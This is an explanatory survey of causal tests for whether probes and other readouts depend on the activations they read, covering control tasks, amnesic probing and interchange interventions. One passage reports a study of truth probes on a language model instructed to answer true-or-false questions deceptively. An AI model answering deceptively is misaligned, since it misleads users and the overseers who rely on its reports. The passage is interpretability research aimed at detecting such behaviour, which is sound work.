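# Causal tests of whether a probe's answers depend on the representations it reads

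## What it means for a readout's answer to depend on an activation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The list at one layer (and, in a language model, at one position in the text) is called an activation. In current language models, an activation typically consists of thousands of unlabeled numbers. To find out what it contains, researchers usually train a second model to read it.

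The most common such device is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a property, such as whether a word is a noun. Belinkov's (2021) critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes the setup with two functions. The target network *f*, whose internal state someone wants to read, maps an input *x* to an output and has the activation *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* to the property *z*. Researchers train *f* first, then keep it fixed while they train *g* on examples whose *z* they already know.

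A readout is any trained device that takes activations and gives an answer. Readouts range from probes to verbalizers, which are entire language models that describe a target network's activations or answer questions about them in words.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and showed that probes could recover many properties from activations. It is less clear what we can conclude from those results, because a readout can be right for two different reasons. Suppose a network is adding 327 and 471. Its activation may contain the sum, 798, which is a computed variable, meaning something the network has worked out from its input and stored. The activation may also still contain 327 and 471, which are raw-input information. A readout that answers "798" could have found the sum in the activation, or it could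 have found the two numbers and added them. In the second case, the addition is reader-side inference, meaning reasoning that happens in the readout and not in the network.

People often confuse two questions. The first is about network dependence, which Belinkov puts as "Does model f use the information discovered by probe g?" The second is about readout dependence, or whether the readout's answer comes from the same part of the activation that the network uses. The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

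Whether a readout's answer depends on the activation matters more as readouts grow more capable. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) describe a verbalizer asked to name the country a person called Alice comes from. The verbalizer might get the country from the target network's activations, or it might recover only the input text from them and answer from what it learned about Alice in its own training. If the verbalizer and the target network learned the same facts, both methods will give the same answer.

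### Two readouts that ordinary inputs cannot tell apart

A toy network shows the difference precisely. It receives two bits, *a* and *b*, each set by its own fair coin flip. Its early layers compute *s* = *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The activation at a middle layer is (*a*, *b*, *s*). The last layer outputs *s* and does not use the other two values.

Two readouts take the middle layer's activation as input, and each is meant to output the XOR. The lookup readout outputs the third number. The recomputing readout calculates *a* XOR *b* from the first two numbers and ignores the third. The network can produce only four activations, (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), and both readouts are right on all four.

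Collecting more test data will not distinguish the two readouts. Three bits allow eight combinations, and the readouts disagree on exactly the four where *s* differs from *a* XOR *b*, which never occur. Both readouts also make zero errors on any training set the network can produce, so training error gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Keeping the probe simple does not always rule out recomputation. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers it reads with a threshold, can read *s* directly, but from *a* and *b* alone it gets at most three of the four cases right. In this network, then, a linear probe with 100% accuracy must be using *s*. But if the network also stored *c* = *a* AND *b* for some unrelated purpose, *a* + *b* − 2*c* would equal the XOR on every input, and a linear probe could be perfect without using *s*. A verbalizer isn't restricted to weighted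 sums, so it could compute the XOR from *a* and *b* alone.

The mistakes real networks make offer a partial way around the problem. If a network sometimes stores the wrong *s*, a lookup readout will repeat the error and a recomputing readout will not. For example, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave the language model Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions, balanced so that it got about half of them wrong, and trained probes to predict the first digit of the *correct* sum. In the late layers, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, whereas repeating the network's own answers would have made them right only about 50% of the time. Either the activations held the correct sum more often than the network wrote it, or the probes were doing the addition.

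To test whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, near the start of the network. Probes there recovered the individual digits of the two input numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum did well only in much later layers. The researchers argue that probes able to add should have been able to do so at layer 5. They conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that is already present. That seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Reading one digit is easier than reading several and combining them, and a probe with only 560 training sums might fail at layer 5 and succeed later because later layers encode the input numbers in a form that is easier to use.

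Another approach is to pick inputs on which the rival explanations predict different answers. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, did so for probes that seem to show a language model settling on its answer partway through its written reasoning. They looked at the moment just before the model wrote the name of a *wrong* candidate. On a synthetic puzzle, a probe for the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, and the same type of probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. What looks like a decision may therefore be the next word. (With a different model, task and probe the final answer was the easier of the two to read, so this is no general law.)

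Han and colleagues could separate the two signals because some inputs make them differ. In the XOR network, *s* equals *a* XOR *b* on every input, so the only way to make them differ is to change *s* directly.

### Reaching in

An old way to test whether one thing causes another is to change the first and see whether the second changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the two go together although neither causes the other. Moving the needle by hand has no effect on the storm. An intervention, in this sense, is a "surgical" change to one variable, meaning that anything else that changes afterwards does so only because of that variable.

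The recomputing readout's answer and *s* are related in the same way as the storm and the barometer. The bits *a* and *b* determine both, so the answer and *s* match perfectly on ordinary inputs even though neither causes the other.

Two warnings from the philosophical literature also apply here. First, the new value of *s* has to be chosen independently of *a* and *b*. If the experimenter looks at the air pressure before setting the needle, the needle and the storm will still be correlated. Second, the edit to *s* should not accidentally disturb *a* or *b*. Such an edit could change the answer by another route, just as a drug trial can show recovery because of the placebo effect rather than the drug's chemistry.

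The simplest edit replaces *s* with a fresh coin flip. The network outputs the coin flip, which equals the true XOR half the time, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The lookup readout's accuracy also falls to 50%, while the recomputing readout's stays at 100%. Agreement with the network distinguishes the two readouts just as well, since the lookup readout matches the network on every trial, including those where both are wrong, and the recomputing readout matches it on only half.

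A more targeted edit copies *s* from one run into another. Suppose we run the network on (1,1), where the activation is (1,1,0), and save the final 0. We then run it on (1,0), where the activation is (1,0,1), and overwrite the last number with the saved 0. The activation is now (1,0,0), which no input could have produced. The network and the lookup readout output 0, while the recomputing readout outputs 1. This edit is called an interchange intervention, and interchange accuracy is the share of such edits after which the network gives the predicted output.

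Copying *s* from another run has an advantage over randomising it. A readout that broke down on unusual activations might also fall to 50% accuracy when *s* is random, but it would not reliably give the other run's answer when *s* is copied. The two runs have to differ in *s*, because otherwise copying leaves it unchanged.

We can also do the reverse, leaving *s* alone and changing a raw bit. Copying *b* from (1,1,0) into (1,0,1) makes the activation (1,1,1). This time, only the recomputing readout changes its answer.

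| What the experimenter does | Network | Lookup readout | Recomputing readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all four inputs | 100% correct | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Randomises *s* | 50% correct | 50% correct | 100% correct |
| Copies *s* from (1,1,0) into (1,0,1) | answers 0 | answers 0 | answers 1 |
| Copies *b* from (1,1,0) into (1,0,1) | answers 1 | answers 1 | answers 0 |

There is a standard formula for the size of such effects. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the indirect effect of an internal variable *z* as

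IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂)).

Here *m* is whatever the experimenter measures, *z*₁ is the value *z* takes naturally on input *x*, and "do" means that the experimenter forces *z* to the value *z*₂. For the input (1,0), forcing *s* from 1 to 0 has an effect of 1 if *m* is the network's output or the lookup readout's answer, and 0 if *m* is the recomputing readout's answer. Most studies take *m* from the network, but the formula works just as well for a readout.

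Actual readouts may well look up *s* on some inputs and recompute it on others. If a readout looks up *s* on a fraction *p* of inputs, randomising *s* lowers its accuracy to 1 − *p*/2, so a score of 75% would suggest that it looks up *s* on half of them. This calculation assumes that the readout treats edited activations like ordinary ones. It may not, because its training did not determine what it should do with (1,0,0).

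### Where to edit and what to watch

The edit has to reach both the network's later layers and the readout. An edit made after the readout has copied the activation can affect only the network, and an edit to that copy alone can affect only the readout. The edit also has to come after the network has calculated *s*. Changing *b* before then will change *s* too, so the network and both readouts will change together, just as they would for a new input.

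With the edit in the right place, the experimenter records the network's output and the readout's answer on the same trials. If both switch to the answer that the copied value implies, both depend on the edited part of the activation, as with the lookup readout.

If overwriting *s* switches the network's answer but not the readout's, the readout is getting its answer from somewhere else. It might be recomputing *s* from *a* and *b*, or reading a spare copy of *s*. In an activation (*a*, *b*, *s*, *s*), where the network uses one copy and the readout uses the other, overwriting the network's copy leaves the readout at 100% even though it recomputes nothing. Changing *b* while leaving both copies of *s* fixed distinguishes the two cases, because only a readout that recomputes *s* will respond.

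Sometimes changing an activation changes the readout's answer but not the network's, which means that the readout relies on something the network is not using at that point. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a partial case in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into features, which are recurring directions that a separate network had learned to pick out. They ranked the features once by their weight in a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. They then ablated chosen features, subtracting them from the activation, and measured the effect on both the model and the probe. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that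 ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's score shifted more when the probe-only features were removed (a relative shift of 0.24) than when the shared ones were (0.05).

The shift in the probe's score is not very surprising, since Tiwari and colleagues chose the probe-only features for their weight in the probe. The gap in the model's behaviour also narrows, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they choose the features on one half of the data and test on the other. The experiment still helps show why one should measure both the probe's score and the model's behaviour.

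If an edit changes neither the network's output nor the readout's answer, we can conclude little. Perhaps neither uses the property, perhaps the edit missed it, or perhaps each used a second copy of it.

### Why the network's behaviour is not enough

Many experiments record only what the network does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that removes a property from the activations and measures how the network's behaviour changes. This directly tests network dependence, and may be enough for someone who wants to know how the network works.

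The network's results in the table cannot test readout dependence, because the readout's answer never feeds back into the network. They would be the same with any readout attached, or with none. A fall to 50% shows that the network uses *s*, but it would occur whether the readout reports *s* or has never used it.

This matters most when the network is wrong, which is also when a readout would be most useful. Suppose a fault makes the network store *s* = 0 for the input (1,0), so it outputs 0. The lookup readout reports 0, which exposes the fault. The recomputing readout reports 1, which is the correct XOR but not the value the network stored. The same ambiguity is central to the eliciting latent knowledge problem, in which a readout called a reporter has to answer questions about the information stored in a predictor.

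## From probe accuracy to amnesic probing, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, Conneau and colleagues trained three networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then froze the networks and trained a probe to tell from the activations whether a sentence's main verb was in the past or present tense. Many studies followed this pattern, and researchers took high probe accuracy as evidence that a network had encoded a property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes how a growing number of researchers went further and used probes to pinpoint the information a network relies on. Between 2019 and 2020, several papers showed why high probe accuracy doesn't establish that a network relies on the property.

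### Probes that learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn to do by itself. They started from part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control version, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it every time the word occurred, so "cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb throughout the corpus.

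The network cannot have stored these tags, because they were drawn after it finished training. To predict them correctly, a probe has to identify the word from the activation and then output the tag it learned for that word. This is a very simple form of reader-side inference, and accuracy on the control task measures how much of it a probe can do. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

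They first tested probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

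Restricting the probe helped in some cases. Cutting the tagging probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% and reduced its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular restriction at the time but did not reliably improve selectivity.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised a great deal, not that it reached 97% by memorising. Comparing networks is more informative. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that took ELMo's basic word vectors as input. A linear probe on this network, which had learned nothing about how words combine, tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer seemed to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the same type of probe got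 about 76% of the random tags right on the untrained network and only 65% on ELMo's second layer. Word identity was apparently harder to extract from the trained layer, so the probe there must have relied more on other information.

However, control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised network instead of a trained one. More fundamentally, a control task does not intervene on the network, so even a very selective probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations.

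### Why the activation always holds enough

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that even asking whether the property is there is less meaningful than it seems. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let *S* be a sentence, *R* the activations that a network computes from it, and *T* a property such as a word's part of speech. Then

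I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*),

where H(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T*, in bits, before seeing the activations and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

The network computes its activations *R* from the sentence *S* alone, so *R* cannot contain more information about the parts of speech *T* than *S* does. This is the data-processing inequality, I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; *R*). If no two sentences ever produce the same activations, we could in principle recover *S* from *R*, so the reverse inequality, I(*T*; *R*) ≥ I(*T*; *S*), also holds. The activations then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, however much or little the network has learned.

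Pimentel and colleagues were writing about BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence. They called the assumption that different sentences get different activations "mild", since there are far more possible vectors than sentences. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later supported this assumption for decoder-only transformers, which predict text from left to right. They proved that these models almost surely give different inputs different activations, both at the start of training and after any finite number of training steps. They also found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models. Their algorithm recovers the exact input text from one layer's activations by trying words at each position until one reproduces the activation. The activations of these models therefore contain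 all the information in the raw input, and it can be extracted in practice.

In the XOR network, the activation (*a*, *b*, *s*) contains one bit of information about the XOR. If we delete *s*, the remaining pair (*a*, *b*) still contains one bit, so the mutual information is the same whether or not the network has computed the XOR.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, in terms of information, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and an activation that encodes the answer. They therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. They also objected to control tasks, which penalise probes for memorising even though much of knowing a language is memorising words. Both points are reasonable if the aim is to measure information, but they don't help determine whether the network or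 the probe computed the answer, and a more powerful probe makes that harder to determine.

Their experiments also show how far real probes are from ideal ones. In 11 languages, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information, because they identify both the word and its context. For labelling grammatical relations, BERT's largest estimated advantage was in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12% of the total uncertainty about the label. For parts of speech, BERT was ahead in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 4% behind. This theoretically impossible result appeared because a probe with limited training data cannot extract everything an activation contains.

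This is why Pimentel and colleagues suggested studying ease of extraction instead. A trained network may add no information about a sentence but still put the existing information into a more usable form. They did not define ease, and they pointed out that counting a probe's layers would not be enough.

### Tense in a network that has no use for it

A property that is easy to extract may still be of no use to the network. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by designing tasks in which a particular property could not help. They used MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs of sentences. For each pair, a network has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose an answer.

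For comparison, they trained the same type of network on an equally large sample of the full collection, in which tense varied. They froze both networks and trained probes to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. With one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.9% of the time when tense had varied in training and 82.8% when it had not, where chance was 50%. Results were similar when the probe had to tell whether the subject was singular or plural (79.5% and 78.8%) and whether the object was (76.1% and 75.5%). Memorising particular words could not explain these scores, because the words that reveal the answer did not overlap between the probe's training and test sets.

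The control was imperfect because the automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the standard labels on only 89% of sentences, so the past-tense set probably included some present-tense sentences. Still, it seems unlikely that a few misclassified sentences would make the two networks almost identical.

Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, the accuracy of the tense probe fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for networks trained on the full collection. But even with random vectors, the probe was about as accurate when tense had varied in training (63.8%) as when it had not (63.1%).

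An artificial task removed the remaining doubt about whether the property was useful to the network. The network had to decide whether two strings made of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect its presence with accuracy considerably above chance. Networks with smaller activations kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity tends to keep parts of its input that it doesn't need.

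### Erasing a property step by step

Because reading a property from a network's representations can't show that the network uses it, amnesic probing removes the property instead. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT for six properties: dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object; fine-grained part of speech, with 45 tags; coarse part of speech, with 12 tags; named-entity labels, which mark the names of people, places and so on; whether a word begins a phrase; and whether it ends one.

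They first ran text through BERT and collected each word's activation at the last layer, a list of 768 numbers. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the property from these activations, using 100,000 words with known labels. The classifier is a matrix *W* with one row of weights for each label, and multiplying *W* by an activation *x* gives each label a score.

The next step removes whatever the classifier was using. The nullspace of *W* is the set of all activations for which *Wx* = 0, meaning that every label gets a score of zero. Elazar and colleagues replaced each activation with the nearest point in the nullspace, an operation called projection. When there are only two labels, and so a single row of weights *w*, the new activation is

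*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*.

This projection subtracts the part of *x* that lies along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged. The old classifier can then no longer detect the property, but a new one may still be able to. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and words with the property cluster around (1, 1) while words without it cluster around (0, 0). If the first number is less noisy, a good classifier will give it more weight, for example *w* = (2, 1). The projection moves (1, 1) to (1, 1) − 3/5 × (2, 1) = (−0.2, 0.4) and leaves (0, 0) where it is. The old classifier now gives both points a score of zero, but they are still in different places, so a second classifier can separate them.

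The third step is therefore to repeatedly train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new classifier came within one percentage point of the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In the two-number example, this happens after the second projection, which leaves nothing of the activation. Real activations have many more directions to lose, but repeated projection still risks removing too much.

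Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced this procedure, iterative nullspace projection, in *Null It Out*, where they used it to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy. The procedure removes the information that linear classifiers can find, but other information about the property may remain.

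Finally, Elazar and colleagues fed the projected activations back into BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

Deleting hundreds of directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations will probably lower its accuracy whatever those directions represent. The first control was therefore to remove the same number of random directions. If this lowers accuracy as much as the targeted removal does, the targeted removal gives no evidence that BERT was using the property.

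The other control checks whether the projection removed more than the target property. Elazar and colleagues attached a 32-number code for the correct label to each projected activation and retrained only the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop; otherwise, the projection removed something else too. They called this a selectivity control, although it has little to do with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. The test somewhat overstates recovery, because adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even with BERT's original activations. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, recovery also doesn't prove that the projection removed nothing else.

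### What BERT lost

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because the input in this version of the experiment included the word to be predicted. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each treatment and the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe on the original activations.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority rate) | Directions removed | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal | BERT with labels restored |
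|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

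The most convincing result is for coarse part of speech. Removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back completely. The pattern for named entities is the same, but the effects are smaller.

The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker, although they look like the most important property. Each round of projection can remove up to one direction for each of the 41 labels, and the classifiers failed only after 18 rounds, or 738 directions. Removing 738 random directions left BERT with only 12.3% accuracy, so random removal would account for about 82 of the 87 points that BERT lost. Restoring the labels also didn't fully repair the damage. The table therefore gives only weak support for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency information matters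 for word prediction.

A later attempt to repeat the experiment also raised doubts about the result for fine part of speech. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, needed more rounds of projection than the original study. In their version, BERT's accuracy was 14.6% after targeted removal and only 4.9% after random removal. However, newer erasure methods that remove far fewer directions did show an effect beyond random damage.

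Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can read but that BERT's predictions do not seem to depend on. Probes identified the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, well above the majority rates, yet BERT's word predictions improved very slightly when Elazar and colleagues erased this information from the last layer. The result applies only to that layer, and BERT may well have used phrase boundaries in earlier ones.

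Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With only six properties, a rank correlation has to be nearly 0.9 to reach conventional significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since one clear exception is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses a property.

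The same gap appears in much newer models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four language models represent hierarchical relations between concepts. In one, Qwen3 14B, a linear method often recovered the relations reasonably well, but changing the activations along the directions it found only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

### When BERT cannot see the word

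BERT was trained mainly to predict masked words, not to copy visible ones, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word masked. BERT had to infer the word from the surrounding text, and its accuracy was about 57% before they removed any information from its representations.

The overall pattern was similar. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random removal, and removing named entities lowered it to 48.4%, compared with 56.9%. Removing phrase boundaries now had a small effect in the expected direction, lowering BERT's accuracy by about 1 point for phrase starts and 1.5 points for phrase ends.

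For dependency labels, the masked experiment failed. The procedure removed 820 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, so some directions must have overlapped and nothing can have been left. Targeted and random removal both gave exactly 4.67% accuracy, presumably because BERT made the same prediction every time. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to only 20.5%.

Removing coarse part of speech also affected some types of word much more than others. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners (words like "the" and "a"), but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. This makes sense, because knowing that a word is a determiner narrows it to a few candidates, while there are thousands of nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation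 marks, the number of times BERT predicted a noun or verb instead rose from 200 to 3,982. These mistakes are good evidence that the projection removed something close to part of speech, rather than merely making BERT worse in general.

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers and ran the rest of BERT on the result. With masked words, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a probe does best may therefore not be where the information matters most.

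When the words were visible, BERT could partly undo the erasure. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, new probes on the layers after it were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal. When they removed it in the second half of the network, the probes were 17 to 46 points less accurate. The early projection removed what a linear classifier could find, but later layers evidently recomputed the part of speech from what remained, much as the recomputing readout computes the XOR from *a* and *b*. An erased property can return before BERT produces its output, so a small effect on that output does not mean that BERT did not use the property.

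### Whose answer the experiment records

A large effect on BERT's output can also mislead, because BERT can depend on the directions a probe reads without depending on the property the probe predicts. This happened when Elazar and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection to Hewitt and Liang's random labels. BERT cannot use these labels, which were invented after its training, yet erasing them hurt its predictions more than removing random directions did, though less than erasing the real properties. This is probably because a probe predicts random labels by recognising words, so erasing the information it relies on also erases word identity, which BERT needs. Elazar and colleagues argue that this makes random labels an unsuitable control for amnesic probing.

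Even when its controls work, amnesic probing tests only whether the network depends on the removed information, because the accuracies measured after removal are all BERT's. Recording the probe's answers as well would not show what the probe relies on. Tiwari and colleagues removed few enough features that their probe could still respond, but iterative nullspace projection continues until *every* linear probe fails. A probe would fail whether it read a part-of-speech tag stored by BERT or merely recognised the word "the" and had learned that "the" is a determiner, so its failure would not show which it was doing.

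## Interchange interventions and edits made with the probe, 2020 to 2024

If an experimenter gives a property a new value instead of erasing it, the network and the probe can both still produce answers, and the new value implies what each answer should be. The experimenter can take the new value from a run on another input, as in an interchange intervention, or push the activation in a direction given by the probe's weights.

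### Swapping a value between two runs

Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced interchange interventions in 2020 to study networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned them into a general test of whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. The paper illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first calculates *S* = *x* + *y*, stores it at a site *L* (a chosen set of its activations), and then adds *z*.

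To test this, the experimenter picks a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6). They run the network on the source and save its activations at *L*. They then run it on the base, replace the activations at *L* with the saved ones, and run the later layers. They make the same swap in the algorithm, replacing the base's *S* = 3 with the source's *S* = 9. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should output 12 too.

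For a network *N*, an algorithm *A*, a base *b* and a source *s*, the hypothesis requires that

*N*(*b* | do(*L* = *L*(*s*))) = *A*(*b* | do(*S* = *S*(*s*))).

If this holds for every pair of inputs, and the matching equation holds for the site that stores *z*, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding site in the network.

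Other hypotheses predict different outputs. If the later layers ignore *L*, the network will still output 6. If *L* holds only *x*, the network will output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if *L* already holds the complete sum, it will output 15. Deleting *L* would be much less informative, because a wrong answer after a deletion could have many causes. With a swap, each hypothesis predicts a particular answer, and general damage to the network is unlikely to produce the particular new answer predicted.

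This advantage is smaller when the network has only two possible outputs, because damage will then produce the predicted output fairly often. Experimenters therefore need many pairs and a baseline.

### How often the prediction holds

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of *n* tested pairs on which they do:

IIA = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*N*(*b* | do(*L* = *L*(*s*))) = *A*(*b* | do(*S* = *S*(*s*)))],

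where 1[...] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. A high IIA supports the hypothesis for the tested pairs but, as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) point out in *PLOT*, does not establish an exact abstraction.

A network can do very well on ordinary inputs and still have a low IIA. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), BERT learned a reasoning task almost perfectly from extra training examples, but swaps at the site supposed to hold an intermediate result rarely had the predicted effect.

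Geiger and colleagues tried their method on BERT with pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm can label these pairs by working out how the matching words are related, then the phrases, then the sentences. BERT labelled 88.5% of new pairs correctly. To test whether it computed the relation between the two object phrases along the way, the researchers took 1,000 examples that BERT got right and made swaps at each candidate site in turn, covering all one million ordered pairs of these examples.

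They found the best match in layer 4, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase, but even there the algorithm fitted only some of the examples. Probes could read the relation at nearly every site, whereas swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Subtracting the probes' accuracy on a control task, as Hewitt and Liang had recommended, did not change this.

### Rotating the activation before the swap

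These swaps replace whole blocks of neurons, but a network may spread a variable across many neurons that also hold other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two bits, *p* and *q*, and has to output their AND. Its middle layer has two neurons,

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*,

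and it outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. This is correct for all four inputs, since only (1, 1) gives a large enough total, 1.88.

Suppose the hypothesis is that *h*₁ stores *p*. The neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source (1, 1). Copying *p* from the source should make the answer "true", because both bits are then 1. But copying *h*₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the network answers "false".

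Swapping *h*₁ gives the predicted answer on 15 of the 16 base and source pairs, an IIA of 94%. But a network whose answers never changed under the swap would still score 75%, because on 12 of the pairs the predicted answer is the same as the original one.

The neurons' values are the two bits rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives *y*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂, which equals *p*, and *y*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂, which equals *q*. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying *y*₁ from the source changes the base to (1, 1), and rotating by 20 degrees again gives neuron values of (0.60, 1.28). The network outputs "true", as predicted, and the same swap works on all 16 pairs.

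In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. For base and source activations *h<sub>b</sub>* and *h<sub>s</sub>*, the edited activation is

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹(*P*₀*Rh<sub>b</sub>* + *P*₁*Rh<sub>s</sub>*),

where *R* is the rotation, *P*₁ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and *P*₀ keeps all the others. The search adjusts *R* by gradient descent so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. The network itself stays frozen.

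Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects and outputs whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but "false" for (A, B, C, C). The network was always right. They tested the hypothesis that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

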